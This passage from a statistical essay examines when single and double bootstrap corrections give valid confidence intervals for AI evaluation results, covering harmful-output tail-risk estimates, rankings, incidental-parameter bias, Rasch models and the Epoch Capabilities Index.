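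A developer with access to the model's weights can instead make rare failures more common in the test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate, and it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

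For instance, they could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would find no failures in 500 answers about 95% of the time, and a bootstrap interval would then contain only zero. The weights give the bootstrap some variation. But a few very large weights can dominate the average, and if the sample contains none of them, every resample will miss them too.

The choice of queries can affect the estimate more than any of these statistical errors. When Angell and colleagues reworded one harmful request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the model that generates the test prompts can change an estimated tail probability by a factor of 100. A confidence interval applies only to the distribution of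 queries used in the test, which may differ from the distribution in deployment.

### Quantiles, maxima and rankings

Evaluators sometimes report a quantile, such as the median cost of a task or the response time that 95% of runs stay under. Quantiles only partly satisfy the smoothness condition. The true median changes smoothly with the distribution, but the sample median must be an observed value or the midpoint of two. Ho and Lee (2005) explain in *Iterated Smoothed Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Population Quantiles* that any interval whose ends are observed values has a one-sided coverage error of order 1/√N. Calibration cannot reduce this order, because moving an end from one observation to the next changes coverage in binomial steps, like those of a pass rate.

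They show that the double bootstrap does help if the evaluator smooths the data by adding a small random amount to every resampled value. The error of the percentile-type interval then falls to order N^(−2/3), so halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data instead of four times as much. The evaluator has to choose a different amount of smoothing for each level. A studentized version has even better coverage, but its intervals are often too long and vary a lot between samples.

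The bootstrap works much worse for the sample maximum. In a data set of 100 queries, the riskiest query appears in 63% of resamples, and the maximum of each of those resamples equals the observed maximum. A new set of queries would almost never have exactly the same maximum. A second level of resampling has the same problem, and a larger data set does not reduce it.

Picking the best of several systems also involves taking a maximum. If two systems have the same true score, the higher of their measured scores is too high on average, by 0.40 times the standard error of the difference between them. Wang gives this standard error as about 4 percentage points for two typical models with accuracy near 50% that answer each of the 164 problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval once. The winner's score is therefore about 1.6 points too high on average. One level of bootstrap correction reduces this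 bias to 0.9 points, and a second level reduces it to 0.8.

The correction does badly because the bias peaks sharply when the systems are tied and falls as the gap grows in either direction. Even when the systems are tied, their measured scores almost always differ, so the bootstrap estimates the bias at a gap where it is smaller. Adding more problems would reduce the standard error, but two levels of correction would still leave about half of the original bias.

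Rankings are even less smooth, since a tiny change in a score can move a system by a whole place. If two systems are tied, the share of bootstrap samples in which the first one wins is equally likely to be 2%, 50% or 98%, and adding tasks doesn't make it converge on one value.

Bootstrap intervals are worse for ranks among many nearly tied systems. Suppose 100 systems have almost identical true scores, with one very slightly ahead, and the errors in their measured scores are independent and equally large. The measured scores are more spread out than the true ones, and the best system can land anywhere among them. If it lands in the middle, 95% of its bootstrap ranks fall between roughly 9 and 92, an interval that excludes its true rank of 1. Its percentile interval would include first place in only about one evaluation in ten.

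Calibration would not detect this. It draws the first-level data sets as if the system's measured rank, near 50, were its true rank, and about 95% of the second-level intervals contain that rank. The evaluator would conclude that the interval needs no adjustment.

Differences between scores are much easier to handle than ranks, because they are plain averages over the same problems. On HumanEval, Wang finds that two models tested on separate sets of problems would need to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing their answers problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to 2–4 points. An evaluator can then report which pairs of systems differ significantly and leave the order of the others open.

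## Does the correction survive when the number of parameters grows with the data?

Many fitted models have a separate parameter for each task or system, so adding tasks adds parameters as well as data. Statisticians call such parameters incidental when the model needs them but they aren't the quantity of interest. In the example with five runs per task, the 100 task means were incidental parameters and the run-to-run variance was the quantity of interest.

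The double bootstrap can work well in models where the number of parameters grows with the data, and it needs far fewer observations per unit than an ordinary bootstrap. But in some of these models repeated corrections never converge to the true value, and in others each level of simulation distorts the data further.

### Why more units make the problem worse

Suppose there are n units with m observations each. The estimate of each unit's parameter has an error with a variance of order 1/m. Positive and negative errors cancel across units, but their squares do not, and in most models the score depends partly on those squares. The result is a bias of order 1/m, however many units there are. The score's standard error is of order 1/√(nm), because it draws on all nm observations. Dividing one by the other gives

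bias / standard error ≈ constant × √(n/m)

In the variance example, this ratio was 3.5 with 100 tasks and would be 7 with 400. A bias of a fifth of a standard error does little harm, because a 95% interval of the right width would still have 94.5% coverage. To get the bias that low without a correction, the evaluator would have to run each of the 100 tasks 1,251 times.

Each level of simulation reduces the order of the bias by another factor of m. Heller and Jochmans use this to derive a condition for each level, which requires the quantity in the third column to shrink towards zero as the data grow. For the variance example, the last two columns give the number of runs per task needed to bring the remaining bias down to a fifth of the corrected estimate's standard error.

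| Levels of simulation | Remaining bias | Must shrink to zero | Runs per task, 100 tasks | Runs per task, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal interval) | 1/m | n/m | 1,251 | 125,001 |
| One | 1/m² | n/m³ | 11 | 50 |
| Two | 1/m³ | n/m⁵ | 4 | 11 |

The powers come from dividing each remaining bias by 1/√(nm) and squaring the result. If the evaluator collects 32 times as many tasks, the number of runs per task must grow 32-fold without simulation, about threefold with one level of simulation, and twofold with two. With h levels, n/m^(2h+1) must shrink to zero. Computing time rises exponentially with h, so a third level would be worthwhile only when there are very few runs per task.

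These conditions concern what happens as data sets grow, so a single data set gives only a rough idea of how close it is to meeting them. The labour-force data that Higgins and Jochmans analysed cover 1,461 women over ten years, so n/m is 146, n/m³ is 1.5 and n/m⁵ is 0.015. By this measure, an uncorrected interval falls far short, one level is borderline and two levels should be enough. But the constants matter too. In their simulations, with n and m fixed, the coverage of the one-level interval ranged from 78% to 97%, depending on the true coefficient.

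### The argument for a second level

Heller and Jochmans write the estimate's error in scaled form, T = √(nm)·(θ̂ − θ), and suppose that in large data sets

T = Z + B

where Z is normal with mean zero and B is the scaled bias. The corresponding errors at the first and second levels of simulation are T∗ = Z∗ + B∗ and T∗∗ = Z∗∗ + B∗∗. Each method then makes a different error:

1. A normal interval treats T as if it were Z, so it is off by B, which is of order √(n/m).
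2. A one-level bootstrap compares T with T∗. Both contain a bias, so the comparison is off only by B∗ − B, which is of order √(n/m³).
3. A two-level bootstrap measures B∗∗ − B∗ in the simulated data and uses it to stand for B∗ − B. What remains is the difference between these two differences, which is of order √(n/m⁵).

The third step works if the bias changes in nearly the same way from the first level to the second as it did from the real data to the first. For models in general, Heller and Jochmans say only that this is reasonable to expect. They prove it for the linear autoregression described earlier,

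y_it = η_i + α·y_i(t−1) + v_it

where η_i is the parameter of unit i and α, which lies between −1 and 1, is the estimand. The shocks v_it must be independent, with a common distribution and finite moments of slightly more than fourth order. The proof puts no restriction on how the unit parameters relate to the starting values. It also needs no stronger assumptions for two levels than for one.

The proof shows that details of the simulation matter more at the second level. The 1/m² term of the bias depends on how far each series starts from its long-run mean. With α = 0.5 and ten periods, this term is −0.035 if every series starts at its mean, and −0.015 if the starting values vary as much as later values do. The difference of 0.020 is larger than the 0.015 that the second level is supposed to correct. Heller and Jochmans therefore start every simulated series from the first value in the real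 data. An earlier bootstrap for the same model started each series from its estimated long-run mean, which is harmless when the aim is only to remove the 1/m term.

The simulations test the case where one level of bootstrap should fail and two should succeed. They set α to 0.5 and used six data set sizes, from 100 units with 10 periods to 10,000 units with 44 periods. The number of periods, m, grew with the cube root of the number of units, n, which kept n/m³ near 0.1. Each size had 10,000 generated data sets, with 199 bootstrap simulations at each level.

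If a method is valid, its p-values for the true α should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two-level p-values were closer to this than the one-level p-values at every size, and they got closer as the data grew, while the one-level p-values stayed too low. Heller and Jochmans show these results as curves, but their formulas indicate the size of the errors. After one level, a bias of 0.5 to 0.6 standard errors remains in all six designs, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the true value 13% to 15% of the time. Without any correction, the bias rises from about 7 standard errors in the smallest design to 27 in the largest.

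### Correcting the estimate before bootstrapping it

Heller and Jochmans say, without giving a derivation, that bootstrapping an estimate after a first-order correction is no improvement on a one-level bootstrap of the uncorrected estimate. If they are right, an evaluator can't replace the second level of simulation with a first-order correction.

Suppose the correction is a fixed number c, the estimated bias. The evaluator subtracts c from the real estimate and from every simulated one, then compares the errors T − c with T∗ − c. The constant cancels, which leaves exactly the one-level bootstrap. In the variance example, the corrected estimate is 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96. The corrected simulated estimates average 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which equals the value used to generate the simulations, so the estimated remaining bias is zero and the interval stays centred on 0.96.

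The result changes if the evaluator recomputes the correction in every simulated data set. A simulated estimate of 0.64 then gets a correction of 0.128, which brings it to 0.768. This is 0.032 below the value used to generate the simulated data, and adding 0.032 to 0.96 gives 0.992, the same answer as the double bootstrap. So Heller and Jochmans's remark does not hold for every way of bootstrapping a corrected estimate. If the correction comes from simulation, recomputing it each time requires a second level of simulation and gives 3θ̂ − 3M₁ + M₂. The evaluator can avoid the second level only if a formula supplies the correction.

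### Nonlinear models

Most models of pass/fail outcomes are nonlinear, and the theory for nonlinear models covers only one level of bootstrapping. Higgins and Jochmans prove that if n and m grow in proportion, the errors of the refitted estimates have the same distribution as the error of the original estimate, including its bias. The result also covers averages over the unit parameters and likelihood-ratio tests. It requires a smooth likelihood and a correctly specified model, so the evaluator must model any dependence between a unit's observations. If m stays fixed while n grows, the estimate generally does not converge to the true value, and in some models even an unlimited number of units would not determine it.

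Their theory also explains why the studentized interval did worse than the basic one in the labour-force simulations. Textbooks recommend the studentized interval because dividing the error by its standard error usually gives a pivot. Here the error still contains a bias of unknown size after the division, so the studentized interval loses that advantage.

The reported coverage of the basic interval was better than expected from the remaining bias alone. The table gives the ratio of that bias to the standard deviation of the corrected estimate, and the coverage that an interval of the right width would have at that ratio.

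| True coefficient | Remaining bias, in standard deviations | Coverage expected with the right width | Coverage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| 1 | −0.81 | 87.2% | 92.1% |
| 1.5 | −1.38 | 72.0% | 78.2% |

The intervals were therefore probably too wide, which partly made up for their being off centre. A second level of simulation could in principle correct both faults. Higgins and Jochmans say it usually improved coverage in several unreported examples, but they don't prove that it should. For the real data they ran 9,999 first-level simulations with 999 second-level simulations inside each, which meant fitting a model with 1,461 intercepts about ten million times.

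Overly wide intervals are a bigger problem in models that multiply two sets of parameters together, such as an item response model in which each item's slope multiplies each system's ability. Xu, Miao and colleagues extend the one-level theory to such models in *Bootstrap Inference in Nonlinear Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*. They prove that the parametric bootstrap reproduces the bias when the numbers of rows and columns in the data grow in proportion.

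They then simulated yes/no outcomes for 30 units over 20 to 40 periods. Each unit and each period had two parameters, and the unit parameters were multiplied by the period parameters. The smallest data sets had 600 outcomes and about 100 parameters. The intervals were for one covariate's coefficient, which had a true value of 0.5. The table gives results for the logistic model, and its last column shows how often the basic interval excluded the wrong value 0.7.

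| Covariate and number of periods | Bias before correction | Bias after one level | Coverage, normal interval | Coverage, basic interval | Basic interval excludes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the multiplying parameters, 20 | 33% | −8% | 61.5% | 98.5% | 48% |
| Independent of the multiplying parameters, 40 | 18% | −2% | 67.9% | 97.7% | 88% |
| Correlated with them, 20 | 67% | 17% | 37.1% | 99.5% | 6% |
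| Correlated with them, 40 | 36% | 13% | 48.6% | 95.2% | 27% |

The third row shows why high coverage can mislead. The interval contained the true value of 0.5 in 99.5% of data sets, but it also contained 0.7 in 94% of them, so it rarely ruled out the wrong value. Xu and colleagues attribute the extra width to skewness. The estimates have a long upper tail, and simulating from an estimate that is already too high can make the tail longer.

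To address this, Xu and colleagues compute the basic interval on a transformed scale, such as the logarithm, and then convert its ends back. This made the intervals considerably shorter and brought coverage closer to 95% when the covariate was independent of the multiplying parameters. When the two were correlated, the transformed intervals had worse coverage than the original ones, whose extra width had compensated for the remaining bias. They mention iterating the bootstrap as an alternative, but note that it requires heavy computation.

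Refitting is also less reliable in these models because the likelihood can have several peaks, and an ordinary fitting routine may stop at the wrong one. Xu and colleagues use a two-step method that should find the highest peak in large samples. In a double bootstrap, the evaluator would have to trust that method to work in hundreds of thousands of unattended fits.

### Corrections that overshoot

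A small model shows how the ladder can fail completely. In a Rasch model, the simplest item response model, the log-odds of success equal a system's ability minus the item's difficulty. Suppose n systems each attempt the same two items once, and the estimand is the gap in difficulty, δ = d₂ − d₁. Maximum likelihood doubles this gap when n is large:

1. A system that solves both items, or neither, gets an infinite ability estimate and contributes nothing to the estimate of the gap.
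2. A system that solves exactly one item gets an ability estimate halfway between the two difficulties. Its fitted chance of solving item 1 is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−δ̂/2)).
3. Among systems that solve exactly one item, the true chance that they solved item 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−δ)), whatever their abilities.
4. Maximum likelihood makes the fitted chance equal the observed share, so δ̂/2 = δ, and δ̂ = 2δ.

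If the true gap is 1, the fitted gap is 2. When the evaluator simulates from this fit and refits, the gap doubles to 4, and a second level of simulation doubles it again to 8. The bootstrap correction then yields 2·2 − 4 = 0, and the double bootstrap yields 3·2 − 3·4 + 8 = 2. Further levels would keep alternating between 0 and 2.

With ten items, maximum likelihood inflates the gap by a factor of only about 10/9, and the corrections converge quickly.

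| Levels of simulation | Two items: average at the last level | Two items: corrected gap | Ten items: average at the last level | Ten items: corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| One | 4 | 0 | 1.235 | 0.988 |
| Two | 8 | 2 | 1.372 | 1.001 |
| Three | 16 | 0 | 1.524 | 0.9998 |

The same rule covers this model and the variance example. If each fit multiplies the quantity by a factor r on average, then after k levels the corrected value is

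θ · (1 − (1 − r)^(k+1))

This converges to θ only if r is between 0 and 2. The variance example has r = 0.8, the ten-item test has r ≈ 1.11, and the two-item test is on the boundary, with r = 2.

Adding systems to the two-item test makes the result more misleading. The one-level interval would shrink around zero, and the evaluator would conclude with growing confidence that the items are equally hard. The two-level interval would shrink around twice the true gap in difficulty. The evaluator can check for this problem without knowing the true gap, because when the corrections are converging, each adjustment is much smaller than the one before. With ten items, the second adjustment is a ninth of the first, but with two items it is as large as the first and has the opposite sign.

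### When the inflation grows at each level

The factor r can change. Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, simulated a logistic regression with 4,000 observations and 400 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. This gives ten observations per parameter, as in a ten-item test. One coefficient had a true value of 4.78, but its maximum likelihood estimate averaged 5.56 over 10,000 data sets, which is 16% too high. The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.34, while standard theory predicts 1.15.

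Zhao and Candès then bootstrapped one of these data sets in three ways. The last column of the table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for a nonzero coefficient in repeated simulations of the same size.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated real experiments | 5.56 | 1.34 | – |
| Parametric bootstrap | 8.68 | 1.55 | 71.1% |
| Resampling observations | 8.63 | 1.71 | 76.3% |
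| Resized bootstrap | 5.54 | 1.39 | 94.4% |

The parametric bootstrap did worse than the standard normal interval, which ignores the bias and had 87.3% coverage. Part of the increase from 5.56 to 8.68 could be chance, since 8.68 comes from a single data set whose estimate may have been above average. But most simulations would be off in the same direction.

The bias depends on signal strength, which is the standard deviation γ of the true log-odds across observations. The stronger the signal, the more the fit inflates the coefficients. The parametric bootstrap simulates from the fitted coefficients, and their signal is too strong for two reasons. The coefficients are inflated, and each of the 400 also contains a random error. These errors largely cancel in an average of the coefficients, but they add to the variance of the log-odds. When the covariates are independent and normal, the variance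 becomes

α²γ² + κσ²

where α is the inflation factor, κ is the number of coefficients per observation, and σ² measures the noise in the estimates. In one of their examples, a true signal strength of 2 became about 3.5 in the fit. The bootstrap therefore measures the bias in a world where the bias is larger than in the real one.

Zhao and Candès fix this by shrinking the fitted coefficients before simulating from them:

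1. Estimate how widely the fitted log-odds would vary for new observations, using an approximation to refitting the model with each observation left out in turn.
2. Multiply all the fitted coefficients by a number s between 0 and 1, simulate outcomes, refit the model and measure the same variation. Repeat this for a range of values of s.
3. Choose the s at which the simulated fits vary as widely as the real one.
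4. Simulate many data sets from these shrunken coefficients. Comparing the refits with the shrunken coefficients gives the inflation factor and the standard error.
5. Build a normal interval around the original estimate with that standard error, and divide both ends by the inflation factor.

In the example with a signal strength of 2, the procedure's estimate was 1.96. If the estimates are roughly normal, 100 simulated data sets are enough for step 4. Zhao and Candès expect the method to be less accurate for unusually large coefficients because it matches only the overall signal strength.

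They didn't test a double bootstrap, but it could increase the error by the same mechanism, because the second level would simulate from refits whose signal is stronger still. Suppose the estimate in the bootstrapped data set was 5.56. One level of correction gives 2·5.56 − 8.68 = 2.44, about half the true value. Two levels give M₂ − 9.36, where M₂ is the average second-level estimate. If refitting inflated the coefficient by the same factor as before, M₂ would be about 13.6 and the result 4.2, a clear improvement. If the stronger signal doubled the coefficient instead, M₂ would be 17.4 and the result 8.0, further from the truth than with one level or none.

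The second-level average might also not exist. For a given number of coefficients per observation, the successes and failures separate perfectly once the signal strength exceeds a threshold, and the fit then has no finite solution. Each level of simulation moves the data closer to that threshold.

Resampling observations also raises the effective number of coefficients per observation towards the same threshold. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct observations, so the number rises from 0.10 to 0.16. A second resample, drawn from the first, contains about 47% of the original observations, which raises it to 0.21.

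Having many parameters can make bootstrap intervals unreliable even in linear regression, where the estimates are unbiased. El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, tested 95% intervals for a single coefficient with 500 observations. When they resampled the residuals, the intervals missed the true value 10% to 15% of the time with 150 coefficients and about 20% with 250. The main cause is the narrowness bias that Hesterberg describes. When they resampled whole observations, the intervals were so wide that they were nearly useless.

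A second level should affect these two methods differently. With least squares and normal errors, resampling residuals makes the intervals too narrow by the same proportion at both levels, so calibration would measure the shortfall correctly. Resampling whole observations makes the estimation problem harder at each level because fewer distinct observations remain. A first-level data set has about 316 distinct observations, but a second-level one has only about 234, too few to determine 250 coefficients.

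El Karoui and Purdom found simpler remedies for the residual bootstrap. With least squares, rescaling the residuals to match the variance of the true errors is enough. For regression methods that give less weight to outliers, rescaling doesn't help because the residuals also have the wrong distribution. It works better to resample the errors made when predicting each observation from a model fitted to the others. They also tried more complicated intervals, including bias-corrected ones, but these performed erratically. They conclude that there may be no single resampling method that works across all problems with many parameters.

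### When the estimate of the bias stays noisy

In the cases so far, the bootstrap either estimated the bias well or missed it systematically. It can also give an estimate that is right on average but stays too noisy to be reliable, however much data we collect. *Bootstrap inference in the presence of bias* (Cavaliere, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) shows that valid intervals are still possible in this third case.

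One of Cavaliere and colleagues' examples is ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero to reduce their variance. Suppose the ridge estimate is 0.8 times an unbiased estimate θ̂. Its bias is −0.2·θ, and the bootstrap estimates this as −0.2·θ̂. If θ is about as large as the standard error of θ̂, the error in the estimated bias is about as large as the bias. They study coefficients that get smaller at the same rate as the standard error, so more data does not reduce this error relative to the bias.

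The basic interval subtracts the estimated bias, so it has the right centre, 0.8·θ̂ + 0.2·θ̂ = θ̂. But its width comes from the spread of the simulated ridge estimates, which is only 0.8 times the spread of θ̂. The interval leaves out the noise in the bias estimate, so its coverage is 88% instead of 95%.

A second level can fix this because the shortfall doesn't depend on θ. Simulated data sets would also show 88% coverage, so the evaluator would use the nominal 98.6% interval and get exactly 95%. In this simple case, the calibrated interval is the same one the evaluator would have computed from the unbiased estimate θ̂. It is valid but loses the precision that the ridge estimate was meant to provide.

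Cavaliere and colleagues state the general result in terms of the bootstrap p-value, which is the share u₁ that Beran's prepivoting starts from. In these problems, the p-value's distribution H isn't uniform, even in large samples. But H doesn't depend on the unknown bias, so prepivoting can still make the p-value uniform. The evaluator can get H from a formula with estimated variances or, if no formula is available, from a double bootstrap.

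Beran used prepivoting to make a valid interval more accurate, whereas Cavaliere and colleagues use it to repair an invalid one. According to *Higher-Order Debiased Estimators for General Treatment Models* (2026), their procedure bypasses the bias without directly estimating or removing it. *Improved inference for nonparametric regression and regression-discontinuity designs* (2025) applies the idea to curves fitted by local smoothing, where the bias depends on how sharply the true curve bends and is hard to estimate well.

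The repair works only if errors in the estimated bias centre on zero, or at least follow the same distribution in the simulated data as in the real data. Neither condition holds in the two-item Rasch model. When the true gap is 1, the actual bias is 1 but the bootstrap estimates it as 2, an error of 1. The first-level data sets are simulated with a true gap of 2, and there the error in the estimated bias is 2. The second level therefore measures an error twice as large as the one it is meant to correct, and no choice of quantiles based on that measurement will give the right coverage.

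## Does it work for capability scores fitted across many systems and benchmarks?

A capability index puts many AI systems on one scale by combining their results on many benchmarks. Its model has one parameter for every system and usually two or more for every benchmark, so the number of parameters grows with the data. The theory suggests that a second level of simulation would help with quantities that average over many systems. For one system's score, an interval of the wrong width is probably a bigger problem than bias, and a single level of simulation can often correct the width.

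### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method, which predicts the score of system s on benchmark b as

1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_s − D_b)))

Here C_s is the system's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A system should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This is an item response model in which each observation is the average score on a whole benchmark rather than a pass or fail on one question.

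Ho and colleagues fitted the model by least squares, with a small penalty on large parameter values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that this earlier method minimises, for M systems and B benchmarks:

Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) · (Σ α_b² + Σ D_b² + Σ C_s²)

Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing every slope by that constant. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, which removed two parameters.

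The data covered 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, so the fit had 179 + 2 × 38 − 2 = 253 free parameters. There were 1,324 scores, or about 5.2 per parameter, 7.4 per system and 35 per benchmark. About four-fifths of the possible system-benchmark pairs had no score.

Epoch converts the raw capabilities to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 · (C_s − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

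This conversion cancels any bias that stretches all the gaps between systems by the same factor, so doubling every gap would leave the ECI unchanged. But it also spreads errors in the two anchor systems' scores to all the other systems. If the fit makes the gap between the anchors 10% too large, a system that should score 170 gets about 166.

### How much bias should remain?

Heller and Jochmans's conditions roughly indicate how much bias each level of simulation would leave. Apart from an unknown constant, each entry in the table is the square of the remaining bias divided by the standard error, so it should be well below 1. All three rows use 7.4 scores per system.

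| Quantity | Systems it averages over | No simulation | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole data set | 179 | 24 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Trend through 13 record-setting systems | 13 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| One system's score | 1 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

The top row contains n/m, n/m³ and n/m⁵. By this measure, an uncorrected interval for an average over all the systems would fail badly, one level of correction would be borderline, and two levels should be enough.

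However, the theorems behind these conditions concern a parameter that all units share, or an average over the units, whereas an ECI score belongs to one system. Its standard error depends mainly on that system's own scores and doesn't shrink when Epoch adds other systems, so a bias of the same size is a much smaller fraction of the standard error, as the bottom row shows. That row extends the formula beyond what the theorems prove, and with only about seven scores, the estimate's distribution may not be close to normal.

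A direct calculation also suggests that the bias in one score is small. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a benchmark's noise, slope and difficulty to calculate how precisely one score determines a system's ECI. Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose scores vary around this curve by 10 percentage points at its midpoint and by less near the ends. One score then determines the ECI with a standard error of 1.9 points for a system expected to score 50%, and 3.2 points for one expected to score 90%, where the curve is flatter.

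If a system has an expected score of 90% on each of seven such benchmarks, the standard error falls to 1.2 points. The estimate is too high on average, because a score that is too high moves it more than a score that is too low by the same amount, but this bias is only about 0.12 points, or a tenth of a standard error. This calculation treats the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties as known, and errors in those would widen the true spread of the estimate.

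### Why the conditions are only a guide

The averages don't show how unevenly the scores are spread across systems. Epoch AI says in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritizes evaluating frontier systems, so smaller ones have patchier coverage. Suppose half of the systems had four scores each, the minimum in the 2025 fit, and the other half had 10.8. The average would still be 7.4, but the systems with four scores would account for most of the remaining bias. This split would raise the one-level figure for the whole data set from 0.44 to about 1.7 and the two-level figure from 0.008 to about 0.09.

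The conditions also assume that each score is separate evidence. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit. It would also raise m without adding information. Epoch's current list includes pairs of related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the effective number of scores per system is probably lower than the count.

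The penalty also departs from the theory, which assumes an unpenalised fit. Its weight is 0.1 divided by the number of free parameters, 253, or about 0.0004. Lowering one capability from 2.65 to 2.55 would reduce the penalty by 0.0002, whereas one score that is 10 percentage points off the curve adds 0.01 to the squared error. The penalty therefore has little effect on a system with several mid-range scores. It matters more when all the scores are close to 0% or 100%, because the curve is flat there and the data barely constrain the parameters.

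Many of the newest benchmarks are in this position. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because few systems do well on them. If so, scores simulated from the fitted model would be even closer to zero than the real ones, and a second level of simulation could bring them closer still. This resembles the logistic regression of Zhao and Candès, in which each refit made the next estimation problem harder.

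Finally, a least-squares fit gives a curve but no rule for how observed scores scatter around it, so the evaluator has to add one before running a parametric bootstrap. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Ho and colleagues say a fit usually takes several seconds at most, so a double correction with 1,000 first-level data sets and a single second-level data set for each would take a few hours on one processor.

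### What the published intervals measure

Each error bar in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how far one system's capability can move from its best-fitting value before the loss, the quantity that the fit minimises, rises by 5%. These bars aren't confidence intervals.

A 5% rise in loss doesn't correspond to any standard confidence level. If the scores have independent, equally large errors and the penalty is negligible, a 95% interval contains the values that raise the squared error by up to 1.96² / (1,324 − 253), or 0.36%. A 5% rise would move the capability about 7.3 standard errors from its best fit, so the error bars would be nearly four times as long as 95% intervals. They would also get longer as Epoch added scores for unrelated systems, because 5% of a larger total loss is a larger rise.

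Epoch AI later switched to bootstrap samples. Its analysis of frontier progress, based on data from 1 September 2026, gives a 90% interval for each system and uses 500 bootstrap samples to estimate trends. Many of the intervals are lopsided. GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) scores 128.8, with an interval from 124.2 to 130.7, which extends more than twice as far below the score as above it. Excluding the anchor, eight of the nine non-reasoning systems that set records on the index have intervals that extend further down than up. The seven record-setting reasoning systems that score above 150 have intervals that extend slightly further up.

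If these are percentile intervals and bias caused the lopsidedness, the interval for GPT-4o should be flipped around its score, to run from 126.9 to 133.4. But the anchors could also have caused the lopsidedness. Raising the raw estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers every ECI score below 150, apart from its own, and raises every score above 150. The intervals could therefore be lopsided because that raw estimate tended to rise in the refits. Comparing the refits before and after conversion to ECI scores would show which explanation is right.

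### The current Bayesian method

Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports data on 59 benchmarks and 264 systems. If the systems still average 7.4 scores each, n/m³ is now about 0.65.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same curve but gives each observed score a beta distribution around it, with standard deviation

2 · s_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

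where μ is the predicted score and s_b is the benchmark's noise level at a predicted score of 50%. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors. Epoch draws many plausible sets of parameters from the posterior distribution and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each system. The capabilities and the benchmark parameters vary together in these draws, so the range allows for uncertainty about the benchmarks. The two anchors have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

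This range is a 90% credible interval, meaning that the model and its priors give a 90% probability that the true value lies inside it. Its coverage over repeated data sets could be higher or lower. The beta distribution provides the missing rule for simulating scores, so Epoch could check the coverage as follows:

1. Treat the fitted capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels as the truth.
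2. Simulate a new score for every pair of system and benchmark that has one, and leave the other pairs empty.
3. Refit the model, convert the results to the anchored scale, and record each system's 90% interval.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often each interval contains the value from step 1.
5. If coverage isn't 90%, calibrate the nominal level.

This calibration needs only one level of simulation, because the posterior provides an interval for every simulated data set. 1,000 simulated data sets would require about 1,000 refits. The calibration would account for the effects of the anchors and the missing scores. It would not detect errors in the model, such as assuming a single ability when systems differ on more than one.

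The simulation should also repeat the steps that Epoch takes before fitting. Epoch includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so chance can decide whether a system is included. It also takes each system's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. If four settings were equally good and their errors were independent and normal, the highest of the four scores would be about one standard deviation too high on average. A simulation that draws one score per pair would miss this bias. Epoch also acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, and the simulation would not reproduce that selection either.

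### Intervals for a single domain

Epoch still uses a percentile bootstrap for its capability indices for individual domains, such as maths and software engineering. It takes about 1,000 posterior draws of the benchmark parameters. For each draw, it resamples a system's scores in the domain ten times with replacement and re-estimates the system's capability each time. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting estimates, of which there are about 10,000.

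This procedure has two nested rounds of simulation, but it isn't a double bootstrap because neither round measures the error of the resulting interval. The outer round represents uncertainty about the benchmarks.

A system needs only two benchmarks in a domain to receive a capability score. With two, half the resamples contain the same benchmark score twice. If the benchmark parameters were known exactly, the interval would run between the capabilities that the two benchmark scores imply. The true capability would lie in that interval only half the time, assuming that each benchmark score is equally likely to be too high or too low.

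Calibrating this interval would not help, because no resample can give a capability outside the range that the individual scores imply. With four scores, even the full range has only 87.5% coverage, so 90% coverage requires at least five scores. Uncertainty about the benchmarks widens Epoch's actual intervals, but it would make up the shortfall only by coincidence. A parametric bootstrap avoids the limit by simulating new scores from the fitted noise.

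### A tested method from educational measurement

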